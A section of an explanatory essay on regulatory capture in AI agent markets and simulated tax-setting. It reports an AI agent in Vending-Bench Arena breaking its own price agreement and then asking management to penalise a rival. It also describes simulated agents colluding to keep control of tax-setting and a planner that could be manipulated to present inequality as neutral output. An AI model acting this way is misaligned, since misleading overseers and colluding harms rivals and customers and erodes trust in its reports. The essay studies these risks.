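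### When the rule-maker is part of the problem

The most serious objection to all these rules is that they create a new form of control. An agent that can influence the tax planner, the platform or the regulator may not need to win customers. Even a rule made without such influence can protect weaker sellers from a better one. Suppose the lobby fines any seller with more than half the sales. When A cuts its price to $1.50 and attracts 80 percent of the customers, it has to raise the price again or pay the fine. B and C therefore have good reason to ask for such a rule, and customers lose the cheaper water if A raises its price.

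Agents can also mislead a regulator. In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol broke its own price agreement and then asked management to penalise a rival. A regulator that relies on public records, such as the output figures in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, is harder to mislead than one that relies on complaints. But a firm can still affect its rival's record. If one firm stops making a product, the other has the whole market for it, and a regulator using a crude detector might fine the firm that stayed.

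In a small example of capture, Karten and colleagues let three simulated workers elect one of themselves to set taxes each year. Two of them repeatedly voted each other in, which the rules allowed, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every tax year, so no group kept control for long. But welfare rose and fell as good and bad tax schedules replaced each other.

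Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version of their planner to increase inequality and present the result as the neutral output of an AI system. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues address this kind of risk by publishing the rules in full before the market opens and recording every penalty in a log that nobody can edit. A participant could then check whether it paid a larger fine than another for the same conduct. The log wouldn't help if whoever wrote the rules had set the thresholds to favor one participant from the start, unless the others could appeal to someone with the power to change them.
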